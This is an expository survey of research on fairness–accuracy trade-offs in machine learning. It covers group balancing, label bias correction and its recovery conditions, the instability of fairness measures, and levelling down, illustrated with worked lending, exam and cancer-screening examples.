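Many classifiers now start from a network that has already learned general features from a large collection of images or text. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested how much balancing helps when researchers adapt such a network to a new task. They used four standard datasets and defined a group as a combination of label and attribute. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387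 of the 162,770 training images.

The simplest method discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On CelebA this leaves about 3% of the data, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.6%. Averaged over the four datasets, it rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. Group distributionally robust optimization, a more complicated method that keeps shifting weight to the group with the highest loss, averaged 80.5%. Its lead came mostly from MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, where it reached 78.0%, compared with 68.9% for discarding data.

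Balancing groups defined this way also changes the proportion of blond people within each sex. In the original CelebA data, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, while in the balanced data both figures are 50%. The improvement may come mainly from this change rather than from the change in group shares, because the model can no longer use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour. The researchers also needed group labels to choose the best version of each model. Without them, worst-group accuracy after discarding data was 10.4 points lower on average.

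Retraining the whole network may not be necessary. In last-layer retraining, researchers train a network in the usual way, then replace its last layer and train only the new layer on held-out data. Earlier work had found that this improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the original data. Experiments in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) did not support the researchers' initial suspicion that the two-stage training itself made the model less biased.

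They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training data and the held-back data, keeping the total amount of data in each stage fixed. Retraining the last layer gave clear gains only when the held-back data were better balanced than the original data, and it lowered worst-group accuracy when they were less balanced. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained entirely on data with the same ratio as the held-back data, especially for online comments. The unexplained gains in earlier work came mostly from steps that had balanced the groups indirectly, such as equalizing the number of examples with each label.

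This means a sweep takes much less computation, since researchers can train one large network and then only a new last layer for each ratio. Results on MultiNLI are another reason not to stop automatically at equal numbers. Worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached one to one, because the best mix for that dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

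## When does accuracy rise as the training data are made fairer?

With unlimited data, making a classifier fairer cannot make it more accurate on the distribution it learned from, because ordinary training already minimizes error there. Accuracy can rise only if the training data misrepresent the people or outcomes in the evaluation, for instance because one group's labels are wrong.

Whether a study can detect such a gain depends on its evaluation labels. If the labels are reliable, perhaps because researchers checked each case again, a model that corrects the bias will score higher. Usually, though, researchers split one dataset into training and test parts, so both parts have the same bias in their labels and the corrected model scores lower.

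*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an American health care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. A test set of recorded costs would contain the same error.

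### One model, two sets of labels

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from each group. In both groups, half the borrowers had a strong credit file and half had a weak one. 80% of those with strong files repaid, as did 20% of those with weak files, so both groups have a true base rate of 50%. But the bank's records wrongly list half of the repayers in group 0 as defaulters, perhaps because staff recorded late payments as defaults for that group only.

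Of the 250 people in group 0 with strong files, 200 repaid, but the records show only 100 repayers. That is less than half, so ordinary training produces Model A, which approves only people from group 1 with strong files. Reweighing the records, as Kamiran and Calders proposed, produces Model B, which approves people with strong files in both groups. Any tilt t between 0.1 and 0.3 has the same effect.

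| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.50 | 0 |
| Errors in group 1, either set of labels | 100 | 100 |
| Errors in group 0, recorded labels | 125 | 175 |
| Errors in group 0, true labels | 250 | 100 |
| Overall error, recorded labels | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Overall error, true labels | 35% | 20% |

Model B is 5 points less accurate than Model A on the recorded labels and 15 points more accurate on the true labels. The two results differ because of 100 people with strong files who repaid but whom the bank recorded as defaulters. Approving them counts as 100 mistakes on the recorded labels and 100 correct decisions on the true ones.

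Correcting wrong labels does not always raise accuracy. If the records were wrong for only 30% of group 0's repayers, 56% of group 0 members with strong files would still be recorded as repayers, and ordinary training would produce Model B without any correction.

### Why an equal opportunity constraint can work

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier from biased records. They assume that the best classifier approves the same share of each group and is wrong about each person with the same probability e, whatever their features. The records for group 1 are accurate. In group 0, each positive stays in the data with probability k₊ and each negative with probability k₋, and each remaining positive is then mislabelled as negative with probability v. In the example, e is 0.2, k₊ and k₋ are 1, and v is 0.5.

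With unlimited data, the classifier with the lowest recorded error among those with equal true positive rates is then the true best classifier, provided that

π₁(1 − 2e) + π₀[(1 − e)k₊(1 − 2v) − e k₋] > 0

π₁(1 − 2e) + π₀[(1 − e)k₋ − e k₊(1 − 2v)] > 0

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' population shares. In the example the left-hand sides are 0.2 and 0.7, so both conditions hold.

The proof first shows that the best classifier satisfies the constraint on the biased records. The bias removes or mislabels positives in group 0 at random, so those still labeled positive are a representative sample of all positives in that group. Model B, for instance, has a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups on either set of labels.

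Blum and Stangl then show that no other classifier satisfying the constraint has a lower recorded error. If a classifier wrongly refuses some people and wrongly approves others in the same group, reducing both kinds of mistake together can keep the true positive rate fixed while lowering the recorded error. This leaves only classifiers that approve too few people in both groups or too many in both. Their recorded error changes linearly with the size of the deviation, so the lowest value must come from the best classifier, approving nobody or approving everybody. The two inequalities rule out approving nobody and approving everybody.

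In the example, Model B makes 275 recorded errors, compared with 375 for refusing everybody and 625 for approving everybody. Model A makes only 225 but violates the constraint. A model that refused all of group 0 would also have to refuse all of group 1, which would add many recorded errors because group 1's labels are accurate.

The conditions can hold even when the bias is severe, if group 0 is small and the best classifier is fairly accurate. If group 0 is at most a third of the population, they hold for every e below 1/4, no matter how many of the group's records are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain. If the first condition fails, constrained training produces a classifier that rejects everyone.

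Whether accuracy rises depends partly on the fairness measure. Equalized odds recovers the best classifier when records are missing, but not when positives are mislabelled. On the recorded labels, Model B has a false positive rate of 0.2 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0, because many people recorded as defaulters had in fact repaid. An equalized odds constraint would rule out the model, even though its false positive rates on the true labels are equal.

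Demographic parity fails when records are missing. Suppose the best classifier makes no mistakes and approves half of each group, but half of group 0's positives are missing from the data. The classifier then approves only a third of the group 0 people in the records but still half of group 1, which violates demographic parity. Blum and Stangl report similar limitations when positives are mislabelled, but this seems to be a mistake. Mislabelling doesn't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still approves the same share of each group, as Model B does.

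Reweighting group 0 to match group 1's label rates works for either kind of bias alone but can fail when they occur together. Suppose a quarter of group 0 are truly positive, half of these are mislabelled as negative, and two-thirds of the true negatives are missing. A quarter of the remaining records are then labelled positive, the same share as in group 1, so the reweighting changes nothing even though half of the true positives have the wrong label.

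### What happens with borderline applicants

Exact recovery depends on the assumption that the best classifier is equally reliable for everyone. Real applicants include borderline cases. To see the effect, suppose the bank uses the credit score from earlier examples, which averages 1 among repayers and −1 among defaulters, instead of strong and weak files. Both groups are the same size and have a true base rate of 50%, and the records are again wrong for half of group 0's repayers. The bank uses the tilt for demographic parity:

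| Tilt t | Demographic parity gap | Error on recorded labels | Error on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20.4% | 32.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 20.9% | 21.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 21.8% | 18.8% |
| 0.167 | 0 | 23.4% | 17.3% |

When error is measured against the recorded labels, the sweep gives the usual convex curve. When it is measured against the true labels, error falls at every step and nearly halves, but the final rate of 17.3% is still higher than the best classifier's 15.9%.

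This is because the wrong labels make repayment look less likely overall, so by the end of the sweep both groups need a two-thirds chance of repaying to get a loan, instead of one half. An equal opportunity constraint leads to the same cut-off. If the bank knew that exactly half of group 0's repayers were mislabelled, it could do better by keeping group 1's threshold at one half and setting group 0's at 0.25 on the recorded probabilities.

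*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the recovery result to any data distribution and any class of models. Its theorem requires the best classifier to be robust as well as fair, and the credit score example shows why fairness alone is not enough.

Favier and colleagues proved a result that explains which biases a tilt can undo. If records are missing at random within each combination of group and label, the recorded odds of a positive label are wrong by the same factor for everyone in a group. A tilt multiplies a group's odds by a constant, so the right tilt corrects this error. Random mislabelling instead makes the recorded probability a linear function of the true one, so the factor varies within a group. In the first example, the records understate the odds of repayment by a factor of 6 for group 0 members with strong files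 and 2.25 for those with weak files, so no single tilt can correct both.

### Estimating the correction from the data

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume instead that whoever assigned the labels tried to be accurate but was biased against a group. In their model, the recorded label probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones, given a certain amount of unfairness. If unfairness is measured by demographic parity, the bias therefore multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant for each group, which a tilt can correct.

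Their method finds the constants by trial and error. Each group has a coefficient c, which starts at zero. The researchers train a classifier, then raise c for groups whose selection rate is below the overall rate and lower it for groups whose rate is above. They weight each group's positives by exp(c)/(1 + exp(c)) and its negatives by 1/(1 + exp(c)), retrain, and repeat. These weights have the same form as the tilt's multipliers, 1 − Hₐ and Hₐ.

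They also multiplied the final coefficients by values from 0 to 1 on the Adult income data. Error was lowest at 0 and unfairness was lowest at 1. The table shows the results at 0 and 1 for several tasks, with unfairness measured as the largest deviation of a group from the overall rate.

| Data and measure | Error before | Error after | Unfairness before | Unfairness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
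| Adult, demographic parity | 14.2% | 16.5% | 0.117 | 0.004 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 14.2% | 14.5% | 0.120 | 0.009 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 31.5% | 35.4% | 0.205 | 0.016 |
| Communities and Crime, demographic parity | 11.6% | 30.1% | 0.421 | 0.011 |

Error rose in every case, but these results cannot show whether the method recovered the true labels, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. If the bias assumption is right, part of the increase is an artefact of the test labels; otherwise, the new models do make more mistakes.

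Jiang and Nachum tested reweighting on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with known labels. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to 2. Ordinary training on these data gave 88.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Reweighting the data until the classifier predicted a 2 for 10% of images raised accuracy to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved by training on the true labels. The method can clearly remove a large bias, but Jiang and Nachum supplied the correct rate of 10%, and a bank rarely knows the corresponding rate for its borrowers.

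### Simulations with known labels

*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) used simulated data to score the same classifiers on biased and unbiased labels. Some datasets were generated from scratch. Others used COMPAS, with its record of who reoffended treated as the truth and label bias added to it. In most of the experiments, the unbiased labels were made independent of the protected attribute.

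They compared ordinary training with three fairness methods: reweighing, a fairness penalty on the training data, and the same penalty on a large set of unlabelled data. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positives that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than ordinarily trained ones on biased labels, but they scored higher on unbiased labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias.

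The result changed when the researchers used COMPAS without first equalizing the groups' base rates. Enforcing demographic parity then lowered accuracy even on the unbiased labels when there was little label bias, and raised it only when the bias was large enough.

In another experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and also removed some of the protected group's positives from the training data, but not from the test data. Ordinary training was unfair to the protected group. Reweighing and the penalty on the training data overcorrected, so the other group had the lower selection rate. Accuracy and fairness both fell as more records were removed. The penalty on unlabelled data kept the selection rates almost equal, because the unlabelled data had the same mix of people as the test data.

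This method therefore depends on having a representative set of unlabelled people. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers called this a critical limitation and objected that all the experiments used synthetic data (NeurIPS, 2019). According to the conference's summary of the discussion, the reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its execution. The simulations show that the choice of evaluation labels can reverse a trade-off, but not how often this happens in real data, because the researchers chose both the true base rates and the bias.

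### Ideal distributions

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that accuracy and equal opportunity trade off when the features separate positives from negatives less well in one group than in another. They prove that in this case one can always construct an ideal distribution on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate.

In their example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1 and half of each group is qualified. In group 1, qualified people average 4 and unqualified people average 0, so the most accurate pass mark is 2, and 2.3% of qualified people fail. In group 0, the averages are 4 and 1, so the most accurate pass mark is 2.5, and 6.7% of qualified people fail. Lowering group 0's pass mark to 2 gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of passing, but raises group 0's error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. If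 unqualified people in group 0 averaged 0, a pass mark of 2 would be both fair and the most accurate.

The ideal distribution in the example is just group 1's distribution applied to group 0, and its existence is no evidence that group 0's true abilities follow it. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ideal distributions are not unique without further assumptions. Claiming a real gain in accuracy still requires showing that the chosen distribution describes the people being judged.

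Adding a feature can produce a real gain in accuracy, however. The researchers proved that an additional feature improves the separation in group 0 exactly when it contains information about the label that the existing features lack. In their example, a second test on which qualified people in group 0 average 2 and unqualified people average 1 would lower the error rate under equal opportunity from 9.1% to 7.3%.

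Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, look for the ideal distribution nearest to the original data. They call a distribution ideal if the most accurate classifier has no fairness gap, and if this remains true whatever the relative costs of wrong approvals and wrong refusals. With one normally distributed feature, a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity exactly when the groups match in three respects:

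- The ratio of positives to negatives.
- The ratio of the standard deviation among positives to that among negatives.
- The distance between the average positive and the average negative, measured in standard deviations.

The groups may still have different averages and spreads. Reweighing achieves the first match, and the researchers describe their method as a second stage that achieves the other two. They measure the distance between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when data from one distribution would look typical of the other. Finding the nearest ideal distribution is tractable if only the disadvantaged group's features change, and harder if both groups' do.

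The exam example shows that training on fairer data may not change a classifier's decisions. If only group 0 changes, the nearest ideal distribution has averages of 0.82 and 4.18 and a standard deviation of 0.84. On these data, the error rate in group 0 falls from 6.7% to 2.3%, the same as in group 1. But the best pass mark is still 2.5, so a school that trained on the steered data would make the same decisions as before, with the same errors and the same opportunity gap of 0.044. The paper gives a general upper limit on the gap that remains when the new classifier is applied to the original data. In this example the limit is 0.42, almost ten times the actual gap.

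The school cannot change new applicants' scores in the same way, because the change depends on who is qualified, which the school does not yet know. Stretching all of group 0's scores together keeps people in the same order, so it does not make the qualified easier to identify. Editing existing scores therefore cannot achieve the lower error found on the ideal distribution, though better exams or data collection might.

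Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested their method on biographies labelled by profession and gender. They shifted and stretched the language model Llama 2's internal representations of the texts. This greatly reduced the differences in true positive rates between men and women, often by at least as much as earlier methods did. Accuracy was between 77% and 79% for all the methods, so this experiment is evidence that steering can improve fairness with little loss of accuracy, but not that it improves accuracy.

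### When the mix of people changes

Accuracy can also rise when every label is correct but the groups' shares in the training data differ from those in the population the model will serve. In an earlier example, a fairness penalty appeared to help because it partly corrected such a mismatch. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact condition under which equalizing the groups' average losses helps.

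Let L₁ and L₀ be the losses of the ordinary model in the majority and minority groups, with L₀ the higher, and let L be the loss in both groups under the constraint. Assume that each model's loss within a group is the same in training and in use. The constraint then lowers the overall loss exactly when

majority's share of the target population < (L₀ − L)/(L₀ − L₁)

The bank described earlier uses one credit-score cut-off for everyone. If group 0 has almost no weight in training, the error rates are 15.4% in group 1 and 18.3% in group 0. Equalizing the error rates makes both 15.9%, which lowers the overall error if group 1 makes up less than about 84% of real applicants. At 70%, the overall error falls from 16.3% to 15.9%, while at 90% it rises slightly.

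Training with a constraint like equalized odds fully recovers the best classifier for the target population if that classifier is fair and the overall shares of positives and negatives are the same as in training, so that only the mix of groups within each label has changed. The classifier's fairness is not enough by itself, because Maity and colleagues constructed a case in which the best classifier for the target population is fair but enforcing fairness during training still makes the model worse.

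The researchers tested the theory on COMPAS with four groups defined by sex and race, repeating the experiment with 100 random splits. On test data with the same group mix as the training data, the constrained model was 66.0% accurate, compared with 66.8% for a model with only a loose constraint. When the researchers resampled the test data to represent all four groups equally, the constrained model was more accurate, at 65.2% compared with 63.4%. This gain comes only from the change in group mix, since both tests use the recorded labels.

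### Whose labels are right?

The claim that correcting labels raises accuracy depends on an assumption about the bias that cannot be confirmed from the data. In the first example, suppose the bank's records are correct, and only 40% of group 0 borrowers with strong files repay. The training data are the same as before, so ordinary training still produces Model A and reweighing produces Model B. But now Model B really is 5 points less accurate, and 150 of the 250 extra loans go to people who default.

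Equal base rates are a strong assumption, and Blum and Stangl accept that it may not be realistic everywhere. They defend it by citing crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. That evidence comes from outside the training data and would not justify the same assumption about loans.

Favier and colleagues derive properties that biased data must have under each combination of assumptions, so the data can sometimes rule out a model of bias. For example, if half of all repayers in group 0 are mislabelled at random as non-repayers, no type of applicant in that group can have a recorded repayment rate above 50%. If a bank finds a type with a recorded rate of 90%, random mislabelling can affect at most 10% of repayers in the group.

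Treating the recorded labels as the truth is also an assumption, though researchers state it less often. Wick and colleagues object that many papers cite biased labels as a reason to build fairer models but ignore that bias when they measure accuracy. The COMPAS labels, for instance, cover only two years and count people who reoffended without being caught as not having reoffended.

Cooper and Abrams (2021) extend this criticism in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. They point out that accuracy usually means "label alignment", or agreement with recorded labels, and that in American lending those labels may reflect lenders' past refusals to lend to qualified Black applicants. Equal opportunity depends on the same labels, so it may also be measured wrongly. They also object to the phrase "cost of fairness", because researchers could equally speak of the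 cost of accuracy, and their choice of phrase implies that fairness is what needs to be justified.

They also doubt that collecting more data on marginalized people is a reasonable way to ease the trade-off. Dutta and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that applicants for jobs, loans or medical care generally want their cases examined more closely, and that institutions can collect more information from every group. This answer is more convincing for a job interview than for a loan application in which the lender demands further documents from people who are in no position to refuse.

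The critique is a good reason to interpret trade-off curves carefully, but a curve based on recorded labels still correctly shows how much agreement with those labels falls as the gap narrows. Wick and colleagues likewise regard the earlier results as sound under the assumptions behind those results. The claim that fairness and accuracy generally agree also needs evidence, and in the COMPAS simulation with unequal base rates, they did not agree until the label bias was large.

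Researchers can make this disagreement concrete by calculating how much label bias would reverse a result. In the first example, the records show 150 defaulters with strong files in group 0. Model B is more accurate than Model A if more than 25 of them (one in six) actually repaid. The bank could find out by checking a random sample of their payment histories.

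## Why do measured curves differ from the smooth curve of theory?

With unlimited data, tilting the label rates gives a smooth, convex curve that reaches a gap of zero. Measured curves can stay flat for several steps, bend suddenly, turn back on themselves or scatter so widely that neighbouring points appear in the wrong order. The sweep, the choice of measure and chance in training each cause some of these shapes.

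### Correcting too far

A curve turns back when its last steps correct too much. Sonoda (2021), in *A Pre-processing Method for Fairness in Ranking*, found a clear case with models that rank people or web pages instead of accepting or rejecting them. The models learned from pairs of items, and Sonoda weighted the pairs so that, when items from two groups were compared, each group would be equally likely to rank higher. The weights depend on coefficients that an algorithm adjusts step by step to shrink the gap between the groups' chances, as in Jiang and Nachum's method.

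Sonoda then multiplied the finished coefficients by a constant and retrained the model. The ranking was most accurate when the constant was 0, which means no weighting, and fairest when it was 1. At 2, the ranking was least accurate and scored poorly on fairness, probably because too many irrelevant items reached the top just for belonging to a particular group. Sonoda's fairness score is the same whichever group is ahead, so the score alone cannot show whether the disadvantage has shifted to the other group.

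The gap in approval rates does reverse in the lending example with 70% of applicants in group 1. If the bank doubles the coefficients that equalize approval rates, it squares the factor by which the weights change each group's odds of repayment.

| Multiple of the coefficients | Demographic parity gap | Group ahead | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | Group 1 | 14.9% |
| 1 | 0.001 | Almost equal | 19.7% |
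| 2 | 0.383 | Group 0 | 30.6% |

The last model has twice the error of the first and a larger gap.

### Another measure, another curve

Whether a method improves the trade-off can depend on which two measures are plotted. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of weighting training records: equal weights, reweighing, and weights found by a genetic algorithm. The comparison used eleven datasets, two of them from screening for depression after childbirth.

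The search began with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label. In each of 50 generations, the algorithm trained a random forest with each set, kept the sets with the best combinations of performance and fairness, and mixed and altered them to produce new sets.

The researchers summarized each method's frontier by its hypervolume, the area of the plot where every point is worse than some model on the frontier. For example, a single model with an error of 0.2 and a gap of 0.1 covers an area of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The researchers measured performance by accuracy or AUC, and fairness by the demographic parity gap or a measure of false negatives. To compute the false negative measure, they multiplied the difference between each group's false negative rate and the overall rate by the probability that an example in the data is a positive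 from that group, then took the largest result.

| Performance measure | Fairness measure | Datasets on which evolved weights beat both other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 of 11 |
| AUC | Demographic parity | 7 of 11 |
| AUC | False negatives | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy | False negatives | 2 of 11 |

Across all datasets, evolved weights had a significantly larger advantage for demographic parity than for false negatives. Using accuracy rather than AUC did not significantly change the advantage.

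Saini and colleagues suggest that demographic parity is easier to improve because it doesn't depend on whether decisions are correct, so a model can often narrow the gap without losing accuracy. The scale of the measures may also matter. If one group's positives make up 10% of the data and the model misses them 20 percentage points more often than average, the false negative measure is only 0.02, so even perfect weights could add very little area.

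The counts are also weak evidence of how a typical evolved model compares with a reweighed one. The genetic algorithm could try 1,000 sets of weights in each run, while the other methods used one set with 1,000 random seeds. The researchers drew the frontiers from test results, so a method whose models vary more will tend to cover more area even if its average model is no better.

Reweighing and equal weights did not differ significantly on either fairness measure. This is consistent with the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, in which reweighing roughly halved the parity gap. Halving a gap of 0.04 adds less than 0.02 to the area, a small change on a plot whose axes both run from 0 to 1.

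### When positives are rare

The make-up of a dataset affects how steady a fairness measure is. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) drew samples of 1,100 people from the Adult dataset. In one experiment they varied the share of positives from 1% to 99%, with equal numbers of men and women. In another they varied the share of women over the same range, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. They trained six types of classifier on two-thirds of each sample, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 50 times.

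As the share of positives changed, the gaps in accuracy and selection rate were the most stable. The opportunity gap became erratic when positives were rare, as did the gap in false positive rates when negatives were rare. The least stable measures were the gaps between groups in how often approvals, or refusals, were correct. Changing the share of women affected every measure much less.

Much of the difference arises because a test set can contain very few positives. With 1% positives, a sample contains 11 positives and its test set about four, or two of each sex. Each sex's true positive rate can then be only 0, 0.5 or 1, and changing the decision for one of these people moves the opportunity gap by 0.5. A curve measured on so few positives would have flat stretches and sudden jumps even if the model changed smoothly. The selection rates are much steadier because they depend on about 180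 people of each sex.

Rare positives can also make a useless model look fair. With 1% positives, the random forest found only 2.9% of them on average, and its AUC of 0.514 was barely better than guessing. If a model misses nearly all the positives in both groups, both true positive rates are close to zero, so the gap between them must be small.

Brzezinski and colleagues found a similar effect without real data. They listed all 553,270,671 possible sets of results for 56 people and counted how often each fairness gap was exactly zero. Equal true positive rates became more common as positives became rarer, while equal selection rates stayed about as common. Their count gives equal weight to every set of results, including those from classifiers nobody would use.

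In the Adult experiment, the test data changed along with the training data, so the results show how the measures respond to different datasets. A sweep with a fixed evaluation distribution could look different, though the number of positives in the test set's smaller group would still limit how much detail the curve could show. The small effect of group shares is also weak evidence that they matter little, because a test set with 1% women contains about four women.

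### The order of the training data

Training a neural network twice on identical data can give noticeably different fairness gaps. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of this variation to the order of the training records. A network goes through its training data many times, and each pass, called an epoch, normally uses a new random order.

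The researchers trained small networks to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, using census survey records of 195,665 people. They measured fairness as the average gap between men and women in true and false positive rates. In one set of 50 runs, the networks had different starting parameters but the same data order, and their fairness rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. In another set, the networks had the same starting parameters but different data orders, and the correlation was 0.04. The networks' F1 scores varied much less than their fairness.

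The last records in training have the most influence. The researchers trained 50 already trained networks for one more epoch, ordering the records so that the women in its final part had a chosen ratio of high to low earners. The epoch contained the same records as any other, but group accuracies shifted considerably, while overall accuracy changed little except at extreme ratios. A one-to-one ratio reduced the gap about as much as established fairness methods did. With one high earner to three low earners, the gap was significantly larger than after ordinary training.

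High-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the share whose prediction changed at least once in later epochs was almost twice that of any other group. Fairness gaps depend heavily on the predictions for such small groups, which have little effect on overall accuracy.

Two corrections that each work alone can also overshoot when combined. Adding the one-to-one ordering to networks trained with reweighing widened the gap, because the bias reversed and disadvantaged the majority group.

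Two neighbouring models in a sweep may differ more because of data order than because of the step between their training distributions. Longer training does not solve this, since the gap was still fluctuating after 3,000 epochs. If the sweep changes only the weights, researchers can use the same order at every step. This should give a smoother curve, but every point will share the peculiarities of that one order.

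Measuring the gap at many epochs of one run would show how large the variation is with little computation. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gaps over epochs 100 to 300 of a single run had almost the same distribution as the final gaps of many separate runs. They used the same split into training and test data throughout, so neither distribution includes the variation from sampling different people. A confidence interval should cover that variation too.

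### Who bears the added error?

Even a smooth curve does not show who receives the extra wrong decisions. In a six-person example from Saini and colleagues, a model accepts neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it accepts only one person, who is in group B. The demographic parity gap falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and accuracy stays at 67%, but nobody in group A benefits, and one of the two people newly rejected in group B was qualified.

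*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and argues that it results from the usual practice of choosing the most accurate model at a given gap. Accuracy falls least when a model changes its most uncertain decisions, and both groups have some of these. The way to close a gap with the smallest loss of accuracy is therefore to raise the worse-off group part of the way and lower the better-off group to meet it.

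The lending example shows how this works for the opportunity gap, if the bank can set a separate cut-off for each group:

| | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 88.5% | 71.8% | 14.9% |
| Gap closed at the lowest error | 84.6% | 84.6% | 15.9% |
| Gap closed by raising group 0 only | 88.5% | 88.5% | 16.3% |

Among 10,000 applicants, closing the gap at the lowest error means refusing about 165 people in group 1 who would have repaid and whom the original model approved. Raising approvals in group 0 alone takes no loans away, but it adds 0.4 points of error because the bank makes more loans to people in group 0 who default. The second model dominates the third on a plot of error against the opportunity gap, so a researcher who selects models from that plot will level down, even unintentionally.

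Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in the standard examples for two popular software packages. On the Adult dataset, they used Fairlearn to equalize selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn, and each time the rate rose for one sex and fell for the other. On the German credit dataset, reweighing with AI Fairness 360 closed the gap by raising the women's rate and lowering the men's.

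Zietlow and others, cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group. Readers cannot see this loss in a study that reports only the gap.

### A frontier with one group on each axis

Plotting one group's error against the other's shows such losses. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, put a Red group's error on the horizontal axis and a Blue group's error on the vertical axis. Every possible classifier is a point on this plot, and the groups have equal errors along the diagonal. Whether one classifier dominates another depends on Red's error, Blue's error and the difference between them.

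The shape of the frontier depends on Red's best classifier and Blue's best classifier. Liang and colleagues call the features group-balanced if each group's best classifier gives that group a lower error than the other group. In that case, the frontier runs between these two classifiers, and every move along it lowers one group's error and raises the other's.

The bank that sees only a credit score is in this position. As it raises its cut-off from the best one for group 1 to the best one for group 0, group 0's error falls and group 1's rises, and the two errors cross at a cut-off in between.

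The features are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both classifiers, perhaps because its records are more accurate. The frontier then has an extra stretch, to the classifier with the smallest difference in error between the groups. Along this stretch, both groups' errors rise as the difference shrinks.

Liang and colleagues give an example that makes this easy to calculate. Half of each group is positive, and the only feature is a score of 0 or 1. The score matches the true label for three-quarters of Red people and two-thirds of Blue people. A classifier that follows the score is best for both groups, with errors of 25% and 33.3%. If the classifier cannot see which group a person belongs to, it can bring the errors closer together only by following the score less often:

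| Share of decisions that follow the score (the rest are coin tosses) | Red error | Blue error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 33.3% | 8.3 points |
| Half | 37.5% | 41.7% | 4.2 points |
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Giving the score less weight makes Red's decisions worse faster than Blue's, because Red's were more accurate to begin with. The errors become equal only when the score has no influence, and by then both groups are much worse off.

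If group is an input, the classifier can use the score for everyone except a third of Red people, for whom it uses a coin toss. This equalizes the two groups' errors at 33.3% by raising Red's error 8.3 percentage points, without lowering Blue's. Liang and colleagues proved that whenever group is an input, the worse-off group has its lowest possible error along the whole frontier, so moving toward equality only raises the other group's error.

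These results concern differences in error between groups. A sweep toward equal approval rates can move in a different direction on the same plot. In the lending example, the tilt toward demographic parity raises both groups' errors and widens the gap between them from 1.5 to 9.7 points. By the standard of Liang and colleagues, the original model therefore dominates the one with equal approval rates.

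### Is it ever right to make both groups worse off?

Mittelstadt and colleagues think that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients. A hospital could first reclassify as high risk some Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which would cause more false alarms but catch more cancers. If a gap remained after the hospital had done as much of this as it considered acceptable, it could close the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. More of their cancers would then go undetected, and no Black patient would benefit.

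They add that such a policy shows too little concern for the people it affects, can stigmatize the group it was meant to help, and can weaken solidarity between groups. It may also distract from slower remedies such as better data and better access to care.

One reply is that some people value equality for its own sake and will accept a loss for everyone to get it. Liang and colleagues don't say whether they should, but include such preferences in their framework because some people have them. They cite an experiment by Fisman and others in which 31% of subjects had such preferences when dividing payoffs. That is a substantial minority, but giving up some money in an experiment is very different from leaving cancers undetected.

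A better reply is that many losses to the better-off group are not the kind of levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize, which is limited to losses that bring the other group no benefit. If a clinic can screen only 500 people, giving a place to a patient in one group means taking it from someone else, so lower detection in one group may be what makes higher detection in the other possible. This reasoning supports many sweeps toward equal opportunity in hiring or university admissions, where places are limited, but not the coin tosses in the score example.

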